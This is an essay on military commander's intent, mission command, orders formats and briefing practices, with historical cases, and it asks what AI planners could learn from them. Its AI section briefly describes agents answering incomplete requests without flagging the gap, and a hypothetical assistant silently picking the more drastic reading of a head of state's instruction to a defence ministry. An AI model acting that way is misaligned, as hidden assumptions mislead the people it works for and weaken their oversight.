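# Commander's intent and mission command: acting on incomplete orders, and what AI planners could take from it

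## Orders, aims and AI planners

Commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose and the conditions the commander wants to exist when it ends. Commanders issue it with their orders so that subordinates can keep acting usefully after the orders themselves stop making sense. It is the central device of mission command, an approach in which superiors state the result they want and leave subordinates to work out how to get it. Designers of AI systems face a similar problem, because people now give these systems long tasks in a sentence or two of ordinary language, leave much unsaid, and are often elsewhere when the missing part turns out to matter.

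### Why orders stop fitting

An order gives a subordinate instructions from a superior, but the person who writes it cannot foresee the events it will govern. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, lists ordinary causes of trouble, such as an unexpected enemy action, a route that becomes impassable, or units using up supplies at a rate nobody planned for. The Army's general position is that no plan can cover every possibility and no one person ever knows enough to make every important decision.

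The person who receives an order is usually the first to see that it no longer fits the situation. The commander who wrote it is further back and works largely from reports. The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Command and Control* (1996, still current) points out that everyone who relays a report interprets it, so it arrives late and somewhat distorted. The commander also lacks the eyewitness's sense of how far to trust it.

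That leaves the subordinate with three options, each with a drawback. Carrying on with the order as written may waste the effort or do harm. Asking for a new order takes time, and the radio may be dead. Doing something else may wreck the plan of a neighboring unit that still expects the original order to be followed.

### Echelons and the five-paragraph order

An echelon is a level of command, such as company, battalion, brigade and division, in ascending order. The Army Study Guide, in *Army Organization*, gives typical US figures: a captain commands a company, a lieutenant colonel commands a battalion of about three to five companies, and a colonel commands a brigade of about three to six battalions. A division, under a major general, has two to five brigade combat teams, usually four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023). Real formations are more complicated.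 A Stryker brigade, named after its eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, has three infantry battalions plus artillery, engineer and support battalions, a cavalry squadron and several separate companies.

Every commander in the middle of the chain is both a subordinate and a superior. The brigade commander receives the division's order, makes a plan, and writes a new order for the battalions, whose commanders do the same for their companies. By the time an order reaches a captain, several people have translated the division's aim into successively smaller tasks, and the captain may have met only the last of them. US doctrine expects the captain to understand the intent only of the battalion and brigade commanders, one and two echelons up.

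US Army orders follow a standard format of five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. A training card from Arkansas Tech University shows what an officer cadet puts in each. The situation paragraph covers, among other things, what the units to the left and right and the unit in reserve are trying to do. The mission paragraph gives the task and its purpose, and who will carry it out, when and where. The execution paragraph opens with the commander's intent, followed by the concept of operations, which is how the unit will accomplish the mission. Sustainment covers ammunition, transport and medical evacuation, and command and signal covers who is in charge and how people will communicate.

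### Task, purpose and method

Mission command rests on the distinction between a task, its purpose, and the method of carrying it out. *Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, gives the example of an order to control a bridge (the task) "in order to prevent the enemy from escaping" across the river (the purpose).

Suppose a company takes the bridge and the enemy starts crossing by boat a mile upstream. The company has completed its task and could dig in, but a captain who knows the purpose can see that holding the bridge has become pointless and that the company should probably move. The Marine Corps ranks purpose above task because events can make the task obsolete, while the purpose tends to last longer.

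The order leaves the method to the company. It might occupy the bridge or cover it with machine guns from a ridge. Blowing up the bridge would also stop the enemy, but would be a serious mistake if the division meant to drive across it the next morning. So a purpose narrows the choice of method without fully settling it, and some limits have to come from another part of the order, the aims of higher headquarters, or things every officer in that army already knows.

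### Mission command and detailed command

Detailed command is one of two broad ways armies have dealt with uncertainty. Headquarters gathers as much information as it can, hoping to make the battlefield predictable. It then makes the decisions and issues explicit orders that prescribe both the result and the method, and subordinates follow them closely. This helps units coordinate, but it is slow, because reports have to reach the top and decisions have to come back down before anyone can react. It also works badly if the enemy cuts communications between headquarters and its subordinates.

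A commander who uses mission command gives up on that degree of certainty and tries to need less. The Army defines mission command as the approach to command and control (its term for exercising authority over assigned forces) "that empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". In practice, commanders issue mission orders, which state the result and leave the method to the subordinate. Marine subordinates have a duty to take whatever steps the situation seems to require, without waiting for permission, and to tell the commander what they have done. The commander can delegate authority but stays responsible for what subordinates do with it.

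The Marine Corps describes the two approaches as the ends of a spectrum and expects every commander to work somewhere between them. The Army's definition also makes the degree of control depend on what is "appropriate to the situation". An air assault needs tight control because helicopters, artillery and infantry have to arrive in a fixed sequence, while a pursuit needs much less. The Army also tells commanders to weigh how well they have trained the unit, how far they trust it, how much risk they can accept and how legally or ethically unclear the situation is. In the Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command* (2020), a paper from the directorate that trains US joint headquarters, one senior officer calls it a myth that mission command means less control, arguing that a shared understanding of intent is itself a powerful way to control people.

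The idea is Prussian and grew out of the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. Statements of a commander's intentions have been part of US Army doctrine since 1905. They regained prominence in 1982, when a new edition of the Army's *FM 100-5* stressed mission orders and subordinates' initiative. According to Baillergeon and Sutherland's *Tactics 101* (2008), however, the phrase "commander's intent" was first specifically discussed in the 1986 edition.

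The meaning of "mission command" has changed since, which can mislead readers of older material. From 2012 the Army used the term for the philosophy, for a staff function and for the computer systems that supported it. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) explains that the 2019 manual limited the term to the approach itself because soldiers found the three uses confusing.

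All of this is doctrine, which describes what an army wants its officers to do. The manuals acknowledge that mission command needs more capable leaders at every level and a lot of training. They also state confidently that history favours it, but that isn't evidence of how often a subordinate with a good statement of intent does what the commander would have wanted.

### Agents, planners and principals

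A principal is the person or body that someone or something else acts for. A subordinate's principal is the commander, and an AI system's is the user or employer. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. An AI planner turns a stated aim into options or a plan, whether or not it also carries them out. A program that only drafts possible routes for a convoy is a planner but not an agent. One that plans a business trip and then books the flights is both a planner and an agent.

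An instruction is underspecified if, even in context, it does not settle which action the principal wants. "Do the usual report" is a complete instruction to a colleague who has written that report every month for a year, but close to useless to anyone else.

Suppose a sales manager tells an AI agent to put together last month's sales report from the available sources. The shared folder holds two spreadsheets, one that the finance team has checked and a half-finished export that counts some orders twice. The manager knows which one to use but never thought to mention it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a task along these lines in three versions. The full version identifies the authoritative source, the ambiguous version mentions only available sources, and the third omits both the guidance about sources and the information about how to submit the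 report.

Huang and colleagues sort such gaps by what is missing, which can be the goal (does the manager want a one-page summary or a full table?), the context (which spreadsheet?) or a constraint (is the agent allowed to open the customer records in the next folder?). A missing constraint is particularly risky in one respect, because the agent can finish the job without it. A five-paragraph order has a place for each kind of information, so the officer writing it will notice an empty paragraph, but a manager typing one sentence into a chat window has no such reminder.

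*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that write long answers to research questions, sorts their responses to a gap in a request into three groups. The agent asks a clarifying question, states an assumption and goes ahead, or answers as if the request were complete, with no sign that it recognised the gap. For the sales report, the third response might produce a neat document with the wrong totals.

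Objective uncertainty is an AI system's explicit doubt about what its principal wants. In formal work this is usually a set of possible aims with a probability on each, whereas a simpler system would treat the literal instruction as a complete statement of what the principal wants. Deference means leaving a decision to the principal or accepting the principal's correction. A system that assigns some probability to having misread its instructions has a reason to let someone correct it.

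### Unstated aims and unsettled ones

Many gaps in orders are harmless. When a commander leaves the method to a captain, the order is incomplete on purpose, and any sensible method will do. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, calls such a detail "underconstrained". The user doesn't need to settle it.

Missing details cause problems when the principal cares about them, and it then matters a great deal whether the principal has already decided. In some incomplete orders, the principal has settled the aim but stated only part of it, as with the sales manager, who knew which spreadsheet to use. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) gives a more serious hypothetical example. A head of state tells an AI assistant to write to the defence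 ministry but does not specify whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out, because the difference is obvious to the speaker. The assistant chooses the more drastic reading, and nothing in the exchange shows that it made a choice.

In the other kind, the aim itself is unsettled. Perhaps the manager hasn't decided whether the report should reassure the board or alarm it. Ram and colleagues stress that such a user is not indifferent, because if shown some alternatives they would accept a few and reject the rest, forming a preference in the process. Outsiders find an unsettled aim hard to spot, and Abbaschian suggests that they usually have to infer it afterwards, from heavy revisions, contradictory explanations or the speaker's inability to clarify what they originally meant.

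If the manager's aim is settled, the AI planner can ask a direct question, such as "which spreadsheet?", which takes five seconds to answer. If the aim is unsettled, the manager has no answer yet, and a direct question may just produce a hasty one. Showing the manager two draft reports would probably work better, but then the planner has helped decide what the manager wants. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, so they can treat an indifferent response to the first draft as a decision.

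Military staffs have the same difficulty without AI. Joint Staff J7 trainers still see planners drafting the commander's intent for the commander, and they warn that these drafts often influence the version the commander issues. They also tell commanders to be ready to modify their intent as the situation changes. Even a well-run headquarters can therefore issue an intent that is partly the staff's, or one that the commander will revise within days.

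Researchers use confusingly similar terms for unstated aims and unformed ones. Abbaschian's "intent underspecification" refers to an aim the speaker has not yet formed. The "task underspecification" that Huang and colleagues study is nearly the opposite. They fix the intended task in advance, remove or blur part of its description, and score every run against the original. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but a good score would show that an agent can cope with unstated aims and would reveal little about how it handles a principal who hasn't made up their mind.

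### The question for AI planners

Armies have long worked on the problem of aims that orders leave unstated. They write down an order's purpose, have subordinates repeat the order in their own words and later explain how they plan to carry it out, and train officers to depart from an order that no longer serves its purpose. Someone designing an AI planner that asks questions and defers to its principal could reasonably want to adopt all of these practices.

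It is unclear whether practices that armies built for human subordinates can serve as a tested template for AI planners that query and defer. Much of mission command exists so that subordinates can act without asking, which is close to the opposite of what many people want from an uncertain AI system. It also depends on things that never appear in the order, such as common training, a shared professional language and mutual trust built over time. "Tested" may also be too strong a word, since the best-known descriptions of these practices come from the institutions that use them.

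## What a commander's intent says, and why it reaches two levels down

Under the U.S. Army's current manual, from 2019, the commander's intent should be a "clear and concise expression" of purpose and end state. Staff officers use the statement to choose between possible plans. Once the operation starts, subordinates may improvise within the limits it sets.

### The parts of the statement

The Army lets commanders choose their own format for the intent, but suggests including a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation, as the headquarters above would see it. Key tasks are the few things the force as a whole has to do, each with its own reason, and they don't belong to any particular subordinate unit. The end state can cover friendly troops, the enemy, the ground and the civilians who live there.

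Suppose a brigade has to open a river crossing for its division. Its commander might write:

> We are opening a crossing so the division can be over the river by dawn and reach the coast road before the enemy's reserves do. We must hold a crossing that tanks can use until the last battalion is over. We must also keep enemy observers off the high ground, because they can direct artillery onto any crossing site. When we finish, the division will be on the far bank with room to deploy, no enemy gun will be able to fire directly at the crossing, and civilians will have a safe road away from the river.

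The Army thinks a statement of commander's intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. It also wants commanders to write the statement themselves and, when possible, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear.

The same brigade's mission statement would be narrower: the brigade seizes the bridge by two in the morning in order to let the division cross. The mission statement also gives a purpose, so it is easy to confuse with the intent. Under the Army's guidance, the intent should go a step beyond the mission statement's "why" rather than repeat it. Here, that means including the coast road, which is the reason for the crossing.

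The concept of operations covers details such as which battalion attacks first and where the artillery goes. It is usually the first part of an order to go out of date, and the intent is there partly to guide subordinates when that happens. A subordinate can depart from the concept to achieve the intent, but can't break the rules of engagement to do so. Those rules are separate from both and govern when and against whom soldiers may use force. The Army makes commanders at every level responsible for making sure their soldiers follow them and the law of war.

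### Whether intent includes method

Armies that say they use mission command define intent differently. NATO has made mission command its overall command philosophy, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cite research showing that Western militaries still differ considerably in how they apply it. They also quote the Australian Defence Force's 2024 doctrine, in which intent expresses the operation's "purpose, method and end state". The US definition leaves out method, though its key tasks come fairly close.

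The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* reproduces a definition, approved for the Marine Corps University, that requires the intent to include only an end state. The purpose is optional, as are the enemy's intentions and weak points. Making the purpose optional seems odd for a service that ranks purpose above task, although a Marine order also gives the purpose in its mission paragraph.

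The case for leaving method out of the intent seems stronger than the case for including it, mainly because subordinates can find the method in the concept of operations, which comes straight after the intent in the order. The argument for including it is that subordinates can adjust to small surprises more easily if they know how the parts of the plan fit together. The argument against, which David Bryant and colleagues summarise in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley (2008), *Command Intent*, is that method blurs the goal and discourages initiative.

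Matthew Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, would go further and abolish the separate intent paragraph. In *Commander's Intent Redux* (2025), he points out that Canadian orders didn't have one before the 2000s. The Army's manual introduces its guidance on intent with a passage by the British field marshal William Slim, who let others write his orders but always drafted "the intention" himself. Rolls argues that Slim meant what officers now call the mission statement.

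Rolls uses a sample order for a river crossing to show that stating the purpose of each task can replace an intent paragraph. A battle group seizes two crossing points so that a second battle group can pass through and attack, which in turn lets a division move forward. The order has no intent paragraph, but it gives every company a task and its purpose.

A 2018 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that US doctrine has departed from German practice by giving the mission statement too much weight, when intent should matter far more. Rolls has shown that armies can fight without the intent paragraph, but not that they fight better without it. Both critics want subordinates to notice the purpose first, and they disagree mainly about where in the order to put it.

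### The part nobody writes down

A subordinate needs a lot of other knowledge to use even a good statement of intent. The Canadian defence scientists Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann built a theory of command around this point. In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, they report that after a year of reading and interviewing commanders, they concluded that neither soldiers nor researchers agreed on what "command" and "control" meant. They define intent as an aim "along with all of its associated connotations", and command and control as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action.

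Explicit intent, in their terms, is whatever the commander has communicated, including orders, briefings and answers to questions. Implicit intent is what the commander leaves unsaid but expects people to know. They compare the two to an iceberg, with explicit intent above the waterline and layers of personal, military and cultural expectations below it. Common intent is the explicit intent people share plus the shared implicit intent that matters to the operation.

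In the river example, a captain might know that the battalion commander hates unreported moves (personal), that a "crossing" for a division has to carry tanks (military), and that soldiers shouldn't put a machine gun in a hospital on the far bank (cultural). People can share explicit intent in an hour at a briefing, but they pick up implicit intent slowly, by training together and watching how others behave.

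The theory has some gaps. Bryant and colleagues see no evidence that the layers have the tidy order of influence that the pyramid diagram implies, and they note that military culture is itself a product of national culture. They also warn that if command and control is defined as establishing common intent, then "common intent improves command" is true by definition, and researchers would have to measure the two separately for the claim to mean much. Still, the distinction explains why two officers can read the same words and act differently.

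Officers can also share an intent without agreeing on what to do. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, uses Pigeau and McCann's pyramid to distinguish two ways of reading an intent statement. Some commanders treat it as a boundary and accept any solution inside it. Others expect subordinates to arrive at roughly the solution they had in mind. Stewart suspects that British officers lean towards the first reading and American officers towards the second, though the evidence is thin. The distinction affects how to judge results such as those from Lawrence Shattuck's experiment with US battalions, because a captain's decision can differ from the commander's own and still fall within the intent.

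### Why two levels

Under US doctrine, each commander's intent fits within the intent of the commander two levels up, and soldiers two levels down should understand and easily remember it. Under British doctrine, as Stewart quotes it, officers and non-commissioned officers are likewise trained to understand the intent two levels up and to command at least one level up.

Nesting means that each aim is a way of achieving the one above. The battalion wants the bridge because the brigade wants a crossing, and the brigade wants a crossing because the division needs to be on the other side. *Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a RAND study, extends this down to the squad leader, whose plan should support the platoon leader's. In its ideal case, the commander's idea of the battle is so sound, and subordinates understand it so well, that the commander could leave before the fighting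 starts without affecting the result.

Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Nelson explained his ideas to his captains. According to Irion and Callison's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, he advised them that no captain could go far wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's, and gave them complete freedom to engage if they couldn't see the flagship's signals. A French marksman shot Nelson early in the fighting, and the fleet went on to win. His captains were also experienced professionals, so the victory can't be credited to the guidance alone.

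In a modern army several commanders stand between a general and a company, and any of them can be killed or lose contact. If the battalion commander is killed, the brigade can give orders directly to a company whose captain knows what the brigade is trying to do. A captain who takes over the battalion also already knows the intent of the brigade commander, who is now their immediate superior. With only one level of intent, that captain would be leading several hundred people towards an aim without knowing why the brigade wanted it achieved.

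Two levels is a compromise, because a longer chain would give a captain more statements to memorise, and the extra ones would be less useful. An aim like "win the campaign" rarely helps anyone choose between a hill and a ford. Nesting also depends on the aim at the top being sound. Builder and colleagues study six battles, including Market Garden, Montgomery's failed airborne operation of 1944, in which the commander's idea was clearly expressed but unsound. They also find that Heinz Guderian at Sedan and Harold Moore at Ia Drang had no clearly expressed concept and relied on doctrine and training instead.

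### The hill, the bridge and the ford

In the river example, a captain's company has orders to hold a hill that covers the bridge. The battalion commander's intent is to keep the bridge open, and the brigade commander's, given above, is to have the division across by dawn. At one in the morning the enemy destroys the bridge, the radio link to the battalion fails, and a patrol reports an undefended ford a mile and a half upstream.

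If the captain knows only the task, losing the bridge changes little, because the company can still hold the hill. The captain would try to report the loss and might send a few soldiers to watch the ford, but mainly in case the enemy used it to get behind the company. At dawn the company would be holding the hill as ordered, but the division would still not be across the river.

Knowing the battalion's intent as well, the captain can tell that the operation is in trouble, because there is no longer a bridge to keep open. But the captain still can't be sure what to do without knowing why the battalion wanted the bridge. It may have been for tanks going forward, or for ambulances coming back, which couldn't use a muddy ford. The most reasonable course is probably to guard the site in case engineers can repair the bridge, and keep trying the radio. Some captains would instead guess that any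 crossing will do.

Knowing the brigade's intent, the captain can see that the ford is the most valuable thing on the map. The division needs a crossing, which doesn't have to be this bridge, and there are perhaps five hours left. So the company should secure both banks of the ford, check whether the bottom and the exits will take tanks, and mark the route. The captain also needs to send one runner to the battalion and another to the brigade, because headquarters can't send anyone across a ford it doesn't know about.

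The key tasks also help the captain. Enemy observers on the hill could direct artillery onto the ford almost as easily as onto the bridge, so the captain has a reason to leave a platoon or two on the hill. The company would still be holding it, but for a different reason from the one in the original order. A captain who had learned only the main goal, "across by dawn", might well have marched everyone upstream.

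Even two levels of intent don't give the captain all the relevant information. The division may already have a second bridge further down the river. A neighbouring company may be counting on fire from the hill to protect its flank. The captain could learn this only from the situation paragraph or the concept of operations. The ford may also turn out to be too deep.

Now suppose the radio comes back, and the battalion commander wants the whole company to protect engineers who will have the bridge repaired by noon. The battalion's aim conflicts with the brigade's, because noon is too late. The battalion commander hasn't heard about the ford, so a short conversation would usually fix this. Doctrine is also meant to keep such conflicts rare. Bernd Horn, a Canadian colonel, stresses in Stouffer and Farley that each commander should answer to only one superior, so that subordinates don't receive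 competing orders.

The case is harder if the captain learns of the battalion's plan from a messenger and can't reply. US guidance on intent has no explicit rule for this. Nesting is a reason to follow the brigade's intent, because the battalion's aim existed only to serve it. But the battalion commander may know something newer, such as a brigade decision to postpone the crossing. With both levels of intent, the captain can notice the conflict but can't tell which intent is out of date. How far a subordinate may depart from an order is a separate question, on which armies have their own doctrine.

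### How statements go wrong

In the early 1990s the psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 US intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Most were between 76 and 200. Rolls gives the same range for a set of 35, so the range is more certain than the count. A 484-word statement is longer than many complete orders ought to be, and subordinates two levels down are unlikely to remember it.

Their content was arguably a bigger problem than their length. Klein's team examined 35 statements from brigade and battalion exercises at the National Training Center, the Army's large exercise ground at Fort Irwin in California. Working with experienced officers, they sorted the text into seven kinds of information:

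- the purpose of the mission, meaning higher-level goals
- the objective, or an image of the desired outcome
- the sequence of the plan
- the reasons for the plan
- key decisions
- "anti-goals", or outcomes to avoid
- constraints and other considerations

According to Stewart, 34 of the 35 statements described the desired outcome, but only eight mentioned any higher-level goal, the kind of information that let the captain at the river see the value of the ford. More than a third of the content was about the plan, which the order already covers elsewhere.

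Klein suspected that the exercise was partly to blame, since it didn't represent any division or corps activity and commanders may have had little to refer to. Surveys elsewhere suggest that officers do value purpose. When 76 Australian officers rated an eight-item version of Klein's list, purpose came third. It came fourth in a survey of 103 British personnel. But these surveys collected opinions, while Klein examined what commanders wrote, so Australian and British statements might look just as bad if analyzed the same way.

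Stewart also reports a survey by A.D. Firth that asked 30 British and 30 American officers what mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 percent of the British officers chose the higher commander's intent, and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose intent, and the rest divided about evenly between task and purpose. With so few officers, the result is only suggestive, and the two groups may have meant different things by "intent". If American officers were used to intent statements filled with details of the plan, it would make sense for them to value intent less.

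One brigade commander at the National Training Center took pride in writing clear, doctrinal intent statements. A surviving example is about 230 words long. It opens with a purpose, protecting the corps rear and the build-up of friendly forces, and closes with an end state. Well over half of the text in between consists of instructions to particular units, such as which hill the light infantry should infiltrate and where the artillery should force the enemy to go. A battalion that failed at one of these tasks would have failed to meet the intent as written, even if it had found a better way to protect the corps.

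Later in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked the brigade commander to clarify the battalion's mission. The slightly exasperated answer was that this was the brigade commander's priority, and that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force would "not be able to get through". This was probably more useful to the battalion than the written paragraph, since it connected the battalion's job to what another unit needed. But the comparison isn't quite fair. The spoken answer covered one task for one listener who had already received the full order, and it was given only because somebody asked.

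Short statements can fail too. The magazine Armchair General gives the example of a commander who wants to "rapidly advance on the objective" and overwhelm the enemy with "violent and synchronized" use of every weapon. No one would plan a slow advance with weak, uncoordinated fire, so this rules nothing out. The captain at the river would learn nothing from it about the ford. An intent statement helps only if it would lead a subordinate to reject an option that otherwise looked sensible.

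Some problems with intent statements arise as they pass down the chain of command. In observations published by the Center for Army Lessons Learned, trainers found that company commanders, trying to support the intents above them, tended to mirror them, including parts irrelevant to a company. This made their own statements long at the level where people have the least time to read.

Horn describes the opposite problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he gave his Canadian battalion detailed orders covering the situation, likely tasks, probable locations and how he meant to keep everyone informed. Months later he saw what one platoon commander had passed on, which was three lines to the effect that nobody knew what was happening, that the platoon should be ready to move, and that it might go anywhere to do security work. Horn had believed his intent was clear, and it may well have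 been to the commanders directly below him. He concluded that commanders have to keep repeating and explaining their intent.

### Lebanon, 2006

Unlike the armies in the failures above, the Israeli army adopted a planning method with abstract, unfamiliar vocabulary in the years before its 2006 war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The method, Systemic Operational Design, combined systems theory with ideas from design. Its supporters hoped to replace step-by-step planning with an understanding of the relationships and tensions within a conflict. Khalidi (2016), in *On the Limitations of Military Doctrine*, concludes that the method caused confusion on the battlefield, where subordinates misunderstood, misinterpreted or ignored orders.

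The Winograd Commission, Israel's official inquiry into the war, reached a similar view of the army's new concept of operations, the document meant to guide how it fought. INSS's *The IDF Implementing Lessons Learned from the Second Lebanon War* (2017) quotes the commission's finding that the document was not clear enough and had no lexicon to translate its instructions into "more common language". At least in the Lebanon sector, nobody had properly connected it to the binding terms that operational commands used. In Pigeau and McCann's terms, the document had changed the explicit part of intent while officers still had the old implicit part.

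A former operations officer of an Israeli reserve battalion describes the effect lower in the chain of command in an account published by The Cove, an Australian Army website. The officer recalls "flowery prose" in written orders and plans, and colleagues who were too embarrassed to admit that they didn't understand the method. The division never gave the brigade an operations order, written or verbal. Instead it sent directives that contradicted one another, sometimes six or seven in a day.

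The battalion entered Lebanon with instructions to take up positions and await orders. Its commander had no time to brief the staff, whose best understanding was that they should look for Hezbollah and destroy it. They expected to stay about 24 hours but stayed eight days.

The officer blames the method for much of this, but was never inside the divisional headquarters, and says the link between its directives and the new design theory appeared to be true in retrospect. Six contradictory directives a day from a division would confuse people whatever terms they used. The battalion's intelligence officer was also untrained, and the brigade's intelligence post was vacant.

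Language was one cause among several, and no one has measured its share. Matthews, a US Army historian, criticises both the reliance on poorly understood theories and the heavy dependence on air power. Celso (2026) lists unclear goals, insufficient political will, weak training of reservists and a strategy preoccupied with avoiding casualties. Tsur (2017) reports that the Israeli army's post-war investigations examined the language of its doctrine and the clarity of its commands. The army later removed the vocabulary of Systemic Operational Design from its tactical doctrine.

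## Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

Horn, the Canadian colonel, learned only months later how little of his intent had reached one of his platoons. Armies use confirmation briefs and backbriefs to find this out the same day.

### From order to rehearsal

The usual sequence in the US Army is:

1. The commander issues the order.
2. Each subordinate immediately gives a confirmation brief, which restates the commander's intent, the unit's own task and purpose, and how its mission relates to those of other units.
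3. The subordinates make their plans.
4. Each subordinate gives a backbrief, which explains how the unit will carry out its mission.
5. The units rehearse, preferably together.

In Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, retired US general Crissman describes going through these steps in Iraq's Anbar Province in early 2007. He commanded a task force of 850 soldiers that was about to clear a city and set up police stations in its most dangerous districts. As soon as the staff finished giving the order, the six subordinate commanders gathered around a large map, and the one with the most important job spoke first. Each talked for only a few minutes, mostly from memory, while pointing at the map. Because they could hear one another, they noticed places where they would need each other's help.

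Crissman later visited each commander to hear a backbrief. Most of them had built a scale model of their part of the city. They went through the operation step by step and explained where they were counting on other units and what worried them, and Crissman gave the staff new guidance based on what they said. Much of the operation did not go as planned, but Crissman reports that leaders who understood the intent adapted and the operation succeeded. The account comes from someone who now teaches these methods to business executives, and nobody can know how the same soldiers would have done without the briefings.

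### Two terms with several meanings

In the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), subordinates give a confirmation brief "immediately following receipt of an order to confirm understanding". The purpose of a backbrief is "to review how subordinates intend to accomplish their mission". The main difference is that subordinates have had time to plan before a backbrief.

The guide takes its definition of the backbrief from FM 6-0, the Army's manual on staffs, and the wording is the same in the 2014 edition, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*. When the Army reorganised its manuals in 2022, it moved planning and the format of orders into a new FM 5-0, as *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* (Stenson, 2022) reports. Rehearsals stayed in FM 6-0, and *The Warfighter Handbook* (2025) refers soldiers to an appendix there. The backbrief is officially a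 type of rehearsal. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* (1998) also included the confirmation brief as a type, but the 2014 list did not.

The Marine Corps uses "confirmation brief" more broadly than the Army does. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a training page, the subordinate also explains how the unit will accomplish its mission, while the commander and staff look for gaps in the plan and conflicts between their plan and the subordinates'. The Army would call much of this a backbrief.

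Older Army texts use "backbrief" for both steps, so a veteran of the early 1990s who recalls giving a backbrief could mean either one. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to a manual on artillery and other fire support, describes two uses. In the first, subordinates repeat what the commander wants and why before leaving the place where they received the order. In the second, the fire support officer explains how the unit will do it.

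### What each step can catch

The confirmation brief is good at catching simple mishearings. If a captain has marked the wrong hill on the map, the battalion commander can correct it in a few seconds.

A confirmation brief can also reveal a missed implied task, one that the order does not mention but the mission requires. For example, a company that has to hold a hill overnight also has to get ammunition up it. *Types of Rehearsals*, published by the Center for Army Lessons Learned in 1991, advises that subordinates should not leave until they can name both their stated and their implied tasks. But people often notice implied tasks only when they start planning, so the backbrief probably catches more of them.

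The backbrief is also the first chance to find plans that clash. One captain may plan to fire across a field at the same hour as the neighbouring company plans to walk through it. If all the captains attend the same backbrief, either of the two might notice. If the commander hears them separately, as Crissman did, only the commander has heard both plans. A combined arms rehearsal, in which subordinate units synchronize their plans with one another, is a better test of timing if the right people attend. In 1999 the Center for Army Lessons Learned quoted trainers who had found that infantry and tank commanders rarely attended the separate rehearsals for supply and medical support, and so did not understand that part of the plan.

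Sometimes the error is in the superior's own order. Esli Pitts, a retired colonel, recalls an example from commanding a tank company (Pitts 2025, in *Planning*). The battalion's operations officer pointed on the map to where the company would fire from to support an attack, and Pitts replied that a large hill stood between that position and the objective. Subordinates need to be willing to point out flaws like this, and they need time to find them. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Rehearsal Scripts* gives the need for time as one reason to let subordinates finish their own planning before the higher unit rehearses.

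The later an error is found, the harder it is to fix. Pitts calls hard questions "inconvenient but fixable" at a confirmation brief or backbrief, but awkward by the rehearsal. The Army tells commanders to avoid major changes at rehearsals and to make only those essential to the mission or to reducing risk.

Pitts also watched an airborne infantry battalion rehearse a night attack on a town at Hohenfels, an Army training area in Germany. Four companies were to use the same route. When the commander asked for final questions, one captain asked which company would go first, and the senior officers realised they had not decided. They quickly devised a scheme and left. The four captains stayed behind and settled the other gaps among themselves, including which company would fire where. The rehearsal had helped the captains, but the battalion's leaders did not hear what they had settled, so the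 commander now understood the plan less well than they did.

### "What will you do if the bridge is gone?"

A subordinate can repeat an order perfectly without understanding it. The captain from the river example might correctly say, "We hold the hill to cover the bridge, so the division can be across by dawn," but a tired officer could read the same words from notes.

The battalion commander would learn more by asking, "What will you do if the bridge is gone?" If the captain says, "Hold the hill," the captain hasn't understood the purpose. A better answer would start from the division's need to cross the river. The captain might also ask whether there is another crossing nearby. If nobody at battalion knows, the order has a gap, and a patrol can look for a ford that evening instead of finding one by luck at one in the morning.

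Units prepare responses to the most common surprises. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* recommends that standing procedures specify what one platoon does if another runs into the enemy. *The Warfighter Handbook* lists unexpected enemy contact among the things to rehearse.

This method only covers situations that somebody thinks to raise. The battalion commander might ask about the bridge but not about what to do if several hundred civilians arrive at the ford at the same time as the tanks. A good answer about the bridge is still some evidence that the captain would handle the civilians sensibly, because it shows that the captain understands what the brigade is trying to do.

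A misreading that both people share is harder to catch. Suppose the captain and the battalion commander both take "over the river by dawn" to mean that the first tanks must be across by then, while the brigade commander means that the last battalion must be. The confirmation brief and the backbrief would both go smoothly. To catch the misreading, someone from the brigade would have to be listening, or one of the two would have to check the brigade's order.

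### Grant and Sherman, April 1864

Ulysses S. Grant took command of all the Union armies in March 1864, during the American Civil War. On 4 April he wrote to William Tecumseh Sherman, his commander in the west, and described what each of the main Union armies would do that spring. Sherman was to attack and break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, and go as far as he could into enemy territory, destroying resources the Confederacy needed for the war. Grant did not give Sherman a plan of campaign and left him "free to execute in your own way", but asked him to send his own plan as soon as he could.

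Sherman's reply of 10 April served as both a confirmation brief and a backbrief. He restated his job in one sentence, saying he was to hit Johnston and damage the enemy's resources as much as possible, and promised not to let side issues distract him. He then explained what each of his three subordinate armies would do. If Johnston retreated behind the Chattahoochee River, Sherman would feint right, pass to the left, and act against Atlanta or the railways east of it. He did not want to plan much further ahead.

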